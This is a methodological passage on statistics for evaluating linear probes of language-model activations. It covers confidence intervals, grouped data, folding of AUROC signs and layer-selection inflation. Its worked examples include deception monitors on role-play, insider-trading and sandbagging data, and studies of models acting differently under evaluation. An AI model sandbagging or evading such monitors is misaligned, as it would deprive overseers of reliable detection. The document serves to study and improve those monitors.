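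A small test set can still be enough to detect a large difference. Bajwa and Poesio's best deception probe had an AUROC of 0.974 on 54 dialogues and 0.706 on 742. The log-odds method gives an interval of 0.87 to just under 1 for the first score and 0.67 to 0.74 for the second. The first score is imprecise, but the intervals don't overlap, so the probe clearly did better on the smaller set.

### Rates from a handful of cases

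A true positive rate is calculated only from the positives in a test set, and a false positive rate only from the negatives. The *AgentDecept* probe caught 7 of 37 positives, which is compatible with an underlying rate anywhere from 9% to 34%. *Multi-scale convolution with efficient channel attention improves benign–malignant classification of spinal tumors* reports a test set with 12 malignant tumours. A classifier that finds 11 of them has a true positive rate of 91.7%, with an interval of 61.5% to 99.8%. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, calculates that estimating a rate of 90% to within 5 percentage points takes about 140 positives, and to within 2.5 points about 550.

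The textbook interval for a proportion p from n cases, p ± 1.96·√[p(1 − p)/n], relies on a normal approximation that fails in small samples. If a model gets all 20 questions right, p(1 − p) is zero and the interval has no width, which wrongly implies that the model is certain to be perfect. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found intervals like this on a real benchmark of 20 questions about using software tools. In their simulations with 100 questions, the nominal 95% interval contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, a modest shortfall. The shortfall is much larger when the rate is high and there are fewer than 50 cases. At some sample sizes in Anglin's simulations, the interval contained the true rate 60% of the time or less.

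The bootstrap has the same weakness. It draws many new samples from the test set with replacement, recomputes the score on each and takes the middle 95% of the results. If all 20 answers in a test set are correct, every resample will also be all correct, so the interval has zero width. Anglin and Bowyer et al. recommend the Wilson interval instead, which pulls the estimate towards one half, as if the test had a few extra successes and failures. For a rate of 0.88 on 30 positives, the textbook interval is 0.76–1.00 and the Wilson interval is 0.72–0.96.

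Researchers want false alarms to be rare, and confirming a low rate takes many negatives. Suppose a probe raises no false alarms on 100 negatives. If its actual false positive rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is 2.95%. So the result can't rule out a rate of nearly 3%. In general, when a probe raises no false alarms on n negatives, the 95% upper bound on its false positive rate is about 3/n, a shortcut known as the rule of three. Showing that the rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 negatives with no false alarms, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000.

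A test set with fewer than 100 negatives cannot measure a false positive rate of 1%, because each false positive raises the observed rate by more than one percentage point. With 50 negatives, the rate can be 0% or 2% but nothing in between. To report the true positive rate "at 1% false positives", a researcher then has to place the threshold above every negative, so the highest-scoring negative determines the result. On new negatives, this threshold has an average false positive rate of 1 in 51, and the chance that its true rate exceeds 1% is 0.99⁵⁰, or 61%. With 1,000 negatives, ten lie above the threshold, and the true rate is probably between 0.5% and 1.8%.

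### When rows are not independent

These formulas assume independent examples. Probe datasets often have fewer independent examples than rows, because researchers paraphrase one fact several times, fill one template with different names or write several dialogues for one scenario. Medicine has the same problem. *Artificial Intelligence for Breast MRI Lesion Classification* warns that the Hanley–McNeil formula may understate the uncertainty when one patient contributes several lesions.

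Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how much more scores vary when test problems share templates, using a benchmark that turns each school maths problem into a template and generates many variants. A small model answered 100 problems at a time. When each problem came from a different template, the standard deviation of its score across draws was 2.7 percentage points. When the problems came from 10 templates with 10 variants each, it was 9.2 points. Ordinary 95% confidence intervals were the same width in both cases, so in the second case they contained the true score only 51% of the time.

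Survey statisticians describe this with the design effect, the factor by which grouping multiplies the variance:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of rows per group, and ρ is the share of the variance that lies between groups. Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74 for the maths templates, so ten variants per template give a design effect of 7.7, and 100 problems provide about as much information as 13 independent ones. Going from five to ten variants per template would lower the standard deviation by only about 2%. Grouping matters much less for programming tasks grouped by the software project they came from, where ρ was about 0.03 for a typical system.

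Suppose a probe is tested on 200 true and 200 false statements, each set made up of ten paraphrases of each of 20 facts, with no facts shared between the sets. If the within-fact correlation ρ is 0.7, the design effect is 7.3, so the standard error is 2.7 times as large as it would be for independent statements. An AUROC of 0.80 then has a confidence interval of about 0.68–0.92, instead of the 0.76–0.84 expected from 200 independent statements per class.

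The usual remedy is to bootstrap whole groups. The researcher draws facts with replacement, keeps all the paraphrases of each drawn fact, computes the AUROC and repeats this a thousand times or more. In *Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior* (2026), a study of conversations between models, resampling by group made the intervals about 1.5 times as wide as resampling single conversations did.

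Resampling whole groups works poorly when there are few of them, because a few groups give a poor estimate of how much groups differ. With Qiu's ten templates, resampling whole templates raised the share of intervals that contained the true score from 51% to 85%, still well short of 95%. Estimating ρ from earlier data and multiplying the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect did better, bringing the share to between 93% and 98%. Anglin finds that resampling the groups and then the rows within each also helps, at least when groups are large.

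Having only a few groups can also make the bootstrap erratic. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tests whether models behave differently when a prompt looks like an evaluation, using 84 generations for each of 20 items. For one effect on harmful replies, the standard large-sample test gave a p-value of 0.025, while a bootstrap that resampled whole items gave 0.18. The effect kept its sign in 99.5% of the resamples, but some resamples contained almost no harmful replies, which made the error estimates unstable. The paper keeps 0.025 as its main result. The direction of the effect looks secure, but 20 items are too few to choose between the two p-values with confidence.

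A contrast pair consists of one positive and one negative example on the same subject. The smaller of Bajwa and Poesio's two test sets has 54 dialogues but only 27 scenarios, each in an honest and a deceptive version with the same question and answer. If a scenario raises the scores of both versions, part of its effect cancels out when the probe is judged on how well it separates positives from negatives. The formula for independent examples can then give an interval that is too wide, whereas for paraphrases it gives one that is too narrow. Resampling whole pairs accounts for the cancellation, but it can't make up for the lack of variety in 27 scenarios.

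### How splitting a pair leaks the answer

Groups also matter when researchers split the data into training and test sets. If five paraphrases of a true statement go into the training set and a sixth into the test set, a probe can get the sixth right by recognising the topic. This raises the test score even if the probe has learned nothing about truth.

With contrast pairs, leakage between the training and test sets can lower the test score instead of raising it. If "The Sun is a star" is in the training set and "The Sun is a planet" is in the test set, a probe with thousands of weights can learn to associate activations about the Sun with the label "true". It will then tend to score the false sentence as true, because the two activations are so similar. Enough split pairs can push the test AUROC below 0.5, and a researcher who ignores the probe's sign would mistake this for signal.

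The solution is to assign each group entirely to one side of the split. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, never splits a pair between folds, and Bajwa and Poesio hold out whole facts. The groups are not always obvious, though. Qiu first kept templates separate within each difficulty level, then found that nearly all the original questions behind one part of the data also appeared in the other part, at a different level. Redoing the split by question left the main result unchanged but made one of the corrected intervals look less reliable. However, Anglin notes that a classifier can legitimately learn the habits of the people in the dataset if it will only ever be used on them.

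### Forty test items

Several of these problems combine in *Intention Collapse* (Vera, 2026), which tests whether a model's activations just before it starts to answer reveal whether the answer will be correct. The study covers three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on three sets of questions, with and without an instruction to think step by step. Each combination has 200 questions, split into 60% for training, 20% for choosing the strength of the penalty on large weights and 20% for testing, so each test set has about 40 questions.

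The probes had tens of thousands of inputs and about 120 training examples, so they could fit almost any labels. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.95 to 1.00 on the training data and from 0.46 to 0.86 on the test data. For Mistral-7B answering school maths problems directly, training AUROC was 1.00 and test AUROC was 0.57, with a bootstrap interval of 0.37–0.79.

Even that interval is probably too narrow. The model got only 11% of these problems right, so the test set should contain four or five correct answers, and the Hanley–McNeil formula gives an interval from just under 0.3 to almost 0.9. On multiple-choice maths problems the same model was right 6.5% of the time, so the test set should contain two or three correct answers. Between 4% and 13% of bootstrap samples would contain none, which makes their AUROC undefined. Vera reports an AUROC of 0.74 for this case without an interval. With three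 correct answers, the standard error would be about 0.17, so 0.74 is compatible with chance.

Of the 17 intervals in this analysis, six lie entirely above 0.5. The clearest cases are Mistral and Qwen answering multiple-choice science questions directly, with AUROCs of 0.86 (0.75–0.95) and 0.82 (0.71–0.91). These probes did detect something that predicts success. Results for step-by-step answers are less stable. The paper's main table gives a second set of AUROCs for these answers, with intervals about half as wide, roughly the width expected from all 200 questions. Llama's AUROC on the multiple-choice maths problems is 0.61 in that table, significantly above chance, but 0.46 in the first analysis. Mistral's on the same problems is 0.54 in the main table and 0.75 in the first analysis, and only the 0.75 is significantly above chance. Qwen on the science questions is the only step-by-step case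 significantly above chance in both.

Intervals like these also leave out the error that comes from the choice of training sample, because they treat the probe as fixed and vary only the test examples. The AUROC of one deception probe, discussed in the next section, ranged from 0.88 to 0.97 depending on the random seed when its developers held out about 17 honest dialogues.

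## What happens when the sign of a probe is chosen after the results are seen?

When a probe's AUROC, A, falls below 0.5, some studies report the folded AUROC, which is the larger of A and 1 − A. Others report the distance from chance, |A − 0.5|, which carries the same information. Either way, AUROCs of 0.20 and 0.80 give the same result, although the first probe puts 80% of the pairs of positive and negative examples in the wrong order and the second puts 80% in the right order.

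Folding also moves the chance level. A probe that detects nothing averages 0.5 only because the results above and below 0.5 cancel out. Folding reflects the lower half upwards, so nothing cancels. The average distance of a normal variable from its mean is √(2/π), or about 0.8, standard deviations. Without signal, therefore,

expected folded AUROC ≈ 0.5 + 0.8 × standard error

| Examples per class | Average folded AUROC of a useless probe | Value that 5% of useless probes exceed, unfolded | The same, folded |
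|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| 50 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| 200 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| 1,000 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.53 |

Folding a probe's score means reporting either its AUROC or one minus its AUROC, whichever is higher. A researcher who folds the score but keeps the cutoff for unfolded scores lets 10% of useless probes through instead of 5%. *Classical Versus Deep Mirror-Symmetry Scoring* (2026), a comparison of thirteen ways to score symmetry in images, reports that folding raises the expected score of methods at chance by 0.8 standard errors and has a negligible effect on the best methods. Folding also affects better probes less. With 20 examples per class, it adds about 0.01 to the expected score of a probe whose true AUROC is 0.6, and almost nothing when the true AUROC is 0.8.

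The bias is small in a single test, but averaging doesn't remove it. Suppose someone runs 30 independent tests of useless probes, each with 20 examples per class, and folds each result before averaging. The average will be about 0.57 with a standard error of only 0.01, which will look like overwhelming evidence of a weak signal. Averaging first and folding afterwards would give a value very close to 0.5.

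### Directions that separate by accident

A larger test set shrinks this bias, but folding has a second effect that doesn't shrink. Two sets of texts usually differ in many ways, such as length, format and vocabulary, and a random direction in activation space will correlate with some of these differences. The direction is as likely to rank the positives low as high, because its opposite is equally likely to be drawn and their AUROCs add up to 1. The unfolded AUROC therefore averages exactly 0.5 over all random directions, but the folded average is higher.

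Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, estimates how far above 0.5 a random direction's AUROC will be, on average, when its score is folded. For a random direction, the expected square of d′ is roughly |δ|²/tr(Σ), where δ is the difference between the two classes' mean activations and tr(Σ) is the within-class variance summed over all entries of the activation. On 400 prompts that studies of evaluation awareness have used to compare models by their folded scores, the formula predicts an average AUROC of 0.570 at a single layer, and the observed value was 0.599. Sampling error alone would give about 0.52 for a test set of that size. A folded score should therefore be compared with the score of a direction that lacks the relevant content, folded in the same way. Noël builds such directions by randomly swapping which prompt in each pair counts as positive, then taking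 the difference of means.

### How a probe loses its sign

Logistic regression and difference of means both learn from labelled examples, so training determines which end of the direction is positive. Methods that find a direction without labels can't determine this. The best-known example, contrast-consistent search, was introduced in 2022. It presents each statement to the model twice, once marked as true and once as false, and trains a probe to give the two versions probabilities that add up to 1 and are far from one half. Replacing every probability p with 1 − p satisfies both requirements equally well, so the method can find a direction that separates true from false statements but can't tell which end is "true". The original evaluation used whichever of the two labellings was more accurate.

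The sign a supervised probe learns in training may also fail to hold when researchers apply the probe to a different task or token position. Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, trained probes on activations at the last token of a prompt to detect conflicts between a passage and what the model remembers. Yen then applied them at the last token of each claim in a different task, in which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct split biographies with an altered year into single claims and sometimes restored the true year. The AUROC for these corrections was 0.94 at the last layer but 0.22 at layer 8 and 0.18 at layer 11. Folding the two low values (taking 1 − AUROC) turns them into 0.78 and 0.82, and a reader might then conclude that the conflict signal is present through much of the network.

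Yen compared 108 claims that restored the true year with 62 that copied the altered one. From sampling error alone, a useless probe would be expected to score between 0.41 and 0.59 on this test, but the middle 95% of random directions at the last layer scored between 0.09 and 0.91. The reversed results at layers 8 and 11 also fall within the range for random directions, so they are not evidence of a conflict signal, whether or not they are folded.

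Yen also found a reversal caused by splitting contrast pairs between the training and test sets. At layer 8, the probe's accuracy on held-out examples was 0.244 when he split the pairs and 0.56 when he kept them together. Flipping the probe's sign would have turned the 0.244 into a misleading 0.76.

### From role-play to sandbagging

The most striking reversals have occurred when probes were transferred to a new dataset. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues trained Apollo Research's deception probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct for *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025). In August 2026, another researcher reproduced nine of the published AUROCs exactly from the released scores, then ran a related test on five smaller Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 9 billion parameters.

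The test used three of Apollo's datasets: role-play (84 honest and 203 deceptive dialogues), insider trading (80 and 91) and sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on an evaluation (512 and 420). The small models processed replies that the 70B model had written instead of generating their own. The researcher averaged each small model's activations over each reply at a layer about a quarter of the way through the network, the same relative depth Apollo had used. For each model, the researcher trained a logistic-regression probe on each dataset and tested it on the other two, for 30 transfers in all.

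The researcher switched to five-fold cross-validation after getting unstable results with 17 held-out honest dialogues. Within a dataset, the probes then worked well, with an average AUROC between 0.88 and 0.91 for each model. Llama-3.1-8B reached 0.9365 on role-play, just short of the 0.94 minimum the researcher had set beforehand. Across datasets, the average AUROC was 0.468, and 11 of the 30 values were below 0.5.

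An average near chance could mean that the probes found nothing in the new datasets, but five of the transfers were far from chance. Probes trained on role-play and tested on sandbagging had these AUROCs:

| Model | AUROC | After flipping the sign |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.157 | 0.843 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.186 | 0.814 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.205 | 0.795 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.221 | 0.779 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.273 | 0.727 |

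A useless probe would have a standard error of 0.019 on the sandbagging data, so these values are 12 to 18 standard errors below 0.5. The other 25 transfers average 0.52. Flipping only the five reversed ones would raise the overall average from 0.468 to 0.565, and folding all 30 would raise it further. The same experiment could therefore support the conclusion that deception probes do not transfer or that they transfer weakly but consistently, depending on whether values were flipped, which many readers would overlook.

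A monitor that ranks replies in reverse is worse than random guessing. Under the equal-spread model, an AUROC of 0.157 corresponds to a d′ of −1.42. With the threshold set for 5% false positives, a probe with that score would catch about 0.1% of the deceptive replies, while random guessing would catch 5%.

The operator can't tell from unlabelled scores that the probe needs flipping. That requires replies from the new setting already labelled honest or deceptive, which are the labels the monitor is meant to provide. Flipping the probe would also reduce the Llama-3.1-8B probe's AUROC on role-play from 0.94 to 0.06, so neither sign suits a stream of conversations that contains both kinds of deception.

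### Why a reversed probe is not a deception probe with the wrong sign

A flipped AUROC of 0.84 can come from a feature other than deception, as an invented example shows. Suppose that deceptive role-play replies have, on average, one more unit of some "deception" feature than honest ones and two more units of a stylistic feature, such as a theatrical tone. The difference of means gives the two features weights of 1 and 2. In a second dataset, deceptive replies again have one more unit of deception, but one unit less of the style. Their average score is then 1×1 − 2×1 = −1 relative to honest replies, and the ranking reverses. Flipping the sign restores the ranking only because of the style, since the deception feature now lowers a reply's deception score.

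The August test couldn't establish whether something like this happened, but the datasets made it possible. The role-play replies are free dialogue, while the sandbagging replies are answers to multiple-choice questions in a set format. Probes trained and tested on sandbagging had AUROCs of 0.99 to 1.00 on every model, even at 1 billion parameters, which suggests that the labels correlate with something easy to detect. The researcher later found that the benchmark a question came from predicted its label with an AUROC of 0.946.

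A probe tends to keep its sign when it is transferred to data in the same format. *Rift* (2026) transferred deception probes on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct between three subject areas, including geography and science, and all six transfers had an AUROC of 1.000. But every lie followed the same template, and the paper warns that the probe may have learned it. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) reports a more general pattern for probes that detect false answers. Across six transfers between datasets, the AUROC tended to be higher when the two datasets' difference-of-means directions were more closely aligned, with a correlation of 0.86.

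Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, found reversals of similar size with other models and data. His probes on Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters had AUROCs of at least 0.998 on clean examples from their own dataset, but as low as 0.147 on other kinds of deception. He didn't test transfer to sandbagging because the models complied too rarely with instructions to perform badly. Both studies therefore found reversals, but neither replicated the other's case.

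A poorly chosen layer might have explained the failures, since the best layer for one kind of deception may not be the best for another. To test this, Kumar retrained the probe on the original data at the layer that worked best for the target dataset. This made transfer slightly worse overall, by 0.048 on the 12B model and 0.028 on the 27B model. He concluded that the difference between honest and deceptive activations points in different directions in different datasets.

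Probes can transfer with the right sign, even to sandbagging. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) reports transfer AUROCs of 0.874 and 0.706 for two versions of the insider-trading scenario and 0.606 for sandbagging. These range from weak to good, and all are above 0.5. Probes trained on the target data reached 0.936, 0.950 and 0.869, so the information was available in every case, but the transferred probes used a less informative direction. The choice of training data and processing evidently matters a great deal.

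### The same replies, averaged differently

The researcher who ran the August test suspected that averaging over the whole reply made the probes unusually sensitive to format, and compared it in a follow-up experiment with averaging over only the last four tokens. For each method, the researcher trained a separate probe on role-play and tested it on 912 sandbagging replies, both in their original form and with each reply replaced by a single stock sentence stating the selected answer. The researcher explored the design on two of the models, then fixed the procedure and ran it on Llama-3.2-3B, which had not been used in the exploration.

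| Tokens averaged | Form of the reply | AUROC | Folded AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole reply | Original | 0.221 | 0.779 |
| Whole reply | Stock sentence | 0.428 | 0.572 |
| Last four | Original | 0.577 | 0.577 |
| Last four | Stock sentence | 0.385 | 0.615 |

On the original replies, changing which tokens were averaged moved the AUROC from well below chance to slightly above it. The stock sentence raised the AUROC by 0.207 with one method and lowered it by 0.192 with the other, a difference of 0.400 (95% interval 0.350 to 0.448). The researcher later fixed an error in how the code had formatted some training dialogues, but this only reduced the difference to 0.395.

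Folding would reverse these conclusions. With whole-reply averaging, the stock sentence removed most of the reversal, but the folded score falls by 0.207. With the last four tokens, the sentence turned a weakly correct ranking into a reversed one, but the folded score rises by 0.038.

The sign clearly depended on a processing choice that papers often mention only in passing, but the experiment doesn't establish that format caused the original reversal. The stock sentence removed the model's reasoning as well as its formatting, so the label no longer described anything deceptive in the text. Removing only the formatting tags made no meaningful difference in the exploratory runs, and on Gemma-2-9B the stock sentence barely changed the result for whole-reply averaging.

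### When folding is justified

Folding makes sense for testing whether a direction carries any linear information about the labels. Two runs of a label-free method might find the same line with opposite signs and have AUROCs of 0.9 and 0.1. The unfolded average of 0.5 would wrongly suggest that the method found nothing. A reversed transfer is also informative. An AUROC of 0.157 on 932 replies shows that the role-play direction is related to something that differs between the two classes.

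Medical researchers also choose signs after seeing the data. *An overview of methods for receiver operating characteristic analysis* (2024) notes that analysts typically choose whichever direction of a test gives an AUROC of at least 0.5. This does little harm if a substance in the blood is lower in sick patients, because doctors can look for low values from then on. The equivalent for a probe would be to choose the sign once and keep it for every later dataset. Folding each dataset or layer separately amounts to choosing the sign again each time.

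A folded score can be a fair measure of linear information if the paper states the fold and compares the score with a floor that is also folded. Yen's significance test does this by measuring the distance from 0.5 for both the probe and the random directions. Even then, two classes with very different score distributions can have a folded AUROC of exactly 0.5, for example when the positives lie at both extremes and the negatives in the middle.

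The claim that a probe reads deception, truth or evaluation awareness implies which class should score higher, so a reversed result is evidence against it. Folding counts the reversed result as a success, which means the sign can no longer refute the claim. If the probe is meant to be a monitor, the folded score describes a detector that nobody could have deployed without first seeing the labels.

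### Fixing the sign on training data

The remedy is to choose the sign before looking at the test labels. Vicidomini does this for a truth direction. He subtracts the activations of one statement in each true–false pair from those of the other, then uses singular value decomposition to find the line along which these differences are largest. Swapping the two statements reverses the difference vector but leaves it on the same line, so he doesn't need to know which statement is true to find the line. He then uses the training folds to choose the sign, which determines which end of the line counts as true, and keeps it fixed for the test fold.

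A direction derived from affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on new affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones, such as "The Sun is not a planet". It ranked false negated statements above true ones in about 92% of pairs. Folding would have hidden this failure by changing 0.079 to 0.921, so the direction would have appeared to capture truth in both kinds of sentence. The direction derived from negated statements partly opposed the affirmative one, with a cosine of −0.415. The sum of the two directions had an AUROC of 0.954 on negated statements.

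Choosing a probe's sign takes few labels if the signal is strong. Under the equal-spread model, comparing the average scores of five positives and five negatives gives the right sign 97% of the time when the probe's true AUROC is 0.8 with the correct sign. At 0.6, it takes about 50 of each to reach the same accuracy. These examples have to come from the setting where the probe will run, and they can't also be included in its test score.

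Choosing the sign on separate data brings the average AUROC of a probe with no signal back to 0.5. It doesn't remove the advantage of a random direction that separates the classes by accident, because that separation is real and will usually have the same sign in the test data. Random directions therefore need to be oriented on the training data before they are tested, just as the probe is.

If labels from the new setting are available, it may be better to retrain the probe on them than to use them to decide whether to flip its sign. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, 500 examples from the target dataset brought the average transfer AUROC above 0.70. More varied training data can also help, even without examples from the target. Kumar found that probes trained on neutral text failed when the writing style changed, such as to pirate talk or sarcasm. After he added some styles to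 the training data, the average AUROC on styles the probes had not seen was 0.979 to 0.983, and he did not need to choose a sign for each style.

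## How much is gained by choosing the layer, the prompt or the threshold on the test data?

A language model has dozens of layers, and researchers usually train a probe at each one. Many studies then report the best-layer score, the highest AUROC that any layer reached on the test set. This score tends to overstate the layer's true AUROC, because each measurement includes random error and the highest one probably had a positive error. The same thing happens when researchers try several prompts, several ways of averaging tokens or every possible threshold and keep whatever does best on the test examples.

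### The best of ten useless layers

Suppose a test set has 42 positives and 42 negatives, and the probes detect nothing. Each layer's AUROC then averages 0.5, with a standard error of √[85/(12 × 42 × 42)] = 0.063. The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of ten independent layers has an expected AUROC of 0.5 + 1.54 × 0.063, or about 0.60.

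| Independent candidates | Average best AUROC, 42 per class | Value that 5% of useless searches exceed, 42 per class | Average best AUROC, 200 per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| 30 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| 60 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.57 |

The inflation grows slowly with the number of candidates, but a few choices can quickly produce many candidates. Ten layers, three prompt wordings and two token positions already make 60 combinations, and one study discussed in a later section compares 480 evaluation-awareness probes on a single test set. A larger test set reduces the inflation because it reduces the sampling error in each candidate's score.

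Each layer of a language model adds an update to the activations it receives, so neighbouring layers contain much the same information. An example that happens to score high at layer 15 will probably score high at layer 16 too. If the errors at ten layers all have a correlation of 0.75 with one another, the expected gain from choosing the best layer is multiplied by √(1 − 0.75), or one half. The best of the ten then averages 0.55, slightly less than the best of three independent layers would.

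When the probes detect something, the inflation depends on how similar the layers' true AUROCs are. If ten independent layers all have a true AUROC of 0.80, the highest score among them will be about 0.87 on a test set of this size. If one layer is far better than the rest, it will score highest despite sampling error, and choosing it on the test data will hardly inflate its score.

### Shuffling the labels and choosing again

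A selection-aware permutation test measures how high luck and choice together can push the score in a particular study. It works as follows:

1. Run the whole procedure on the real labels: train a probe at every layer and record the highest AUROC.
2. Shuffle the labels among the examples, so that they no longer have any connection with the activations.
3. Run the whole procedure again on the shuffled labels, including the training, any folding and the choice of layer, and record the highest AUROC.
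4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a thousand times or more.
5. Compare the real score with the recorded maxima. Their 95th percentile is the selection floor, and the share of them that equal or exceed the real score is the p-value.

Within each round, every layer has to receive the same label shuffle, which preserves the correlation between layers. The test then accounts for the similarity of neighbouring layers without requiring an estimate of the effective number of independent layers. If the examples come in contrast pairs, the shuffle should swap labels within pairs.

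Two common shortcuts give a floor that is too low. Shuffling the labels many times at one fixed layer ignores the effect of choosing the layer, so with 42 examples per class the floor is about 0.60 however many layers the study tried. Shuffling once and searching all the layers accounts for that choice, but gives only one draw from the distribution of maximum scores, which may be well below the 95th percentile.

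Averaging the shuffled-label scores over layers also removes the gain from choosing the best layer. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* trained probes on shuffled labels and reports a mean AUROC of 0.488 over all layers. But at the best layer for each model and writing style, the shuffled-label scores averaged 0.56 and reached 0.622. These are the fair baseline for a best-layer score, rather than 0.488. Probes trained on the real labels still scored higher, at 0.71 to 0.77, so they did detect something.

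The permutation test shows whether luck could explain a best-layer score, but correcting the score requires nested cross-validation. The researcher divides the data into, say, five folds and sets one aside. They cross-validate within the other four to choose the best layer and the best penalty on large weights, then retrain the probe with those settings on all four and test it on the fifth. They repeat the whole process until each fold has been the test fold once.

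The layer used on each test fold is chosen without that fold's data, so a procedure with no signal averages about 0.5. Different folds may select different layers, so the result describes the whole procedure rather than any one probe. The correction is sometimes negligible. In a study covered in a later section, a nested check changed the AUROC by only 0.001.

### Famous athletes and invented ones

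Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, ran the selection-aware test on four Polish language models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. He collected names of athletes, cities, writers and musicians. Each of these four domains has 42 well-known names, such as the footballer Robert Lewandowski, 42 real but obscure ones, and 42 invented ones that sound plausible in Polish. He asked each model for a one-sentence answer to a question about each name, and recorded the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model answered.

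He then tried to separate the known names from the invented ones in two ways. One was a logistic-regression probe at each layer. The other needed no training labels and measured how widely activity is spread over a layer's neurons. He used two measures of spread, Σpᵢ² and the entropy −Σpᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is neuron i's share of the total squared activation. Σpᵢ² is high when a few neurons dominate, and the entropy is high when many contribute. For each model he reported the better of these two measures, at its best layer. All the AUROCs are folded.

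With 32 to 60 layers and two measures, each model has 64 to 120 candidates. He shuffled the labels 10,000 times for the spread measures and 1,000 times for the probes, and chose the best candidate again after each shuffle. For athletes, the floors were between 0.70 and 0.74, whereas readers usually take 0.5 as chance. An audit of a compliance detector, described in the next section, has a similar floor of 0.714.

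| Model | Spread, best | Spread, held out | Spread, floor | Probe, best | Probe, held out | Probe, floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.946 | 0.928 | 0.701 | 0.991 | 0.977 | 0.726 |
| 4.5B | 0.984 | 0.968 | 0.713 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.742 |
| 7B | 0.957 | 0.940 | 0.705 | 0.990 | 0.977 | 0.721 |
| 11B | 0.972 | 0.970 | 0.709 | 0.997 | 0.991 | 0.730 |

The observed scores are well above the floors, and no shuffle came close to matching them. In the other three domains, the spread measures scored 0.95 to 1.00 and the probes 0.99 to 1.00. For the held-out columns, Brzezinka split the athletes in half 200 times, each time choosing the layer and measure on one half and scoring that choice on the other. This lowered the AUROC by at most 0.018, and part of that drop may come from choosing with only half the names.

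The floors also show how much neighbouring layers overlap. Under the normal approximation, about 34 independent folded scores would produce the smallest model's floor of 0.701, although the search covered 64 candidates. For the other three models, the equivalent number is also roughly half the number of candidates. But the floors for the probes are higher than the approximation gives even if every layer is independent. Retraining the probe on each shuffle probably adds variation that the formula leaves out, which is a good reason to run the test rather than rely on the formula.

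The spread measures separated known from obscure real athletes with AUROCs of 0.97 to 1.00, as well as they separated known from invented ones. This suggests that the known and invented names don't differ only because invented names are unusual strings. The measures also separated obscure from invented athletes to some degree, with AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.82, which Brzezinka treats as an upper limit on what the look of the names contributes. That contribution may be zero for the smallest model, whose AUROC of 0.699 is just under the floor of 0.701 for a comparison of the same size. The bootstrap interval of 0.585 to 0.808 lies above chance, but he computed it after choosing the layer and kept that layer fixed, so it doesn't account for the selection.

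Brzezinka clipped the largest activations at the 99th percentile before measuring the spread, a choice the permutation test did not include. When he compared four clipping settings on the smallest model, this one was the most favourable, with a best-layer AUROC of 0.944 for the entropy against 0.890 to 0.910 for the others. All four are far above the floor, so the finding that some layer separates the names is secure. But at the specific layer he reports as best, the AUROC fell to between 0.51 and 0.78 under the other settings, so which layer is best depends on the clipping.

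### When the floor is higher than the score

Brzezinka also tested whether a model's activations predict if it will answer correctly about an athlete it knows. He sampled five answers about each of the 42 known athletes and had another language model check them. An athlete counted as "correct" if all five answers passed, or if at least four or at least three did under looser rules. The rest counted as "hallucinated". A twelfth combination was unusable because it had only one hallucinated athlete.

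| Model | Correct answers required | Hallucinated / correct | Probe AUROC | Floor from one shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 5 | 36 / 6 | 0.681 | 0.806 |
| 1.5B | 4 | 31 / 11 | 0.824 | 0.666 |
| 1.5B | 3 | 23 / 19 | 0.584 | 0.677 |
| 4.5B | 5 | 26 / 16 | 0.762 | 0.675 |
| 4.5B | 4 | 17 / 25 | 0.807 | 0.675 |
| 4.5B | 3 | 6 / 36 | 0.796 | 0.708 |
| 7B | 5 | 18 / 24 | 0.706 | 0.819 |
| 7B | 4 | 12 / 30 | 0.897 | 0.728 |
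| 7B | 3 | 8 / 34 | 0.772 | 0.787 |
| 11B | 5 | 9 / 33 | 0.929 | 0.744 |
| 11B | 4 | 5 / 37 | 0.805 | 0.870 |

Five of the eleven probes score below their own floor, including two with AUROCs near 0.8, which would look good compared with 0.5. Each floor comes from a single shuffle, so most are too low, and they vary a lot by chance. One shuffle gave 0.675 with 17 hallucinated and 25 correct athletes, and another gave 0.819 on a different model with 18 and 24.

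The best result, 0.929 for the largest model, is based on only nine hallucinated athletes. With so few, 51 independent layers without signal would have a floor of roughly 0.86, so the choice of layer alone probably doesn't explain the result. But it is also the highest of eleven, and Brzezinka calls it suggestive but not established. The contrast with the first experiment is still clear. Even the smallest model's activations distinguish famous athletes from invented ones almost perfectly, but that model answered correctly all five times for only 6 of the 42 famous athletes.

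### Choosing the layer before the test

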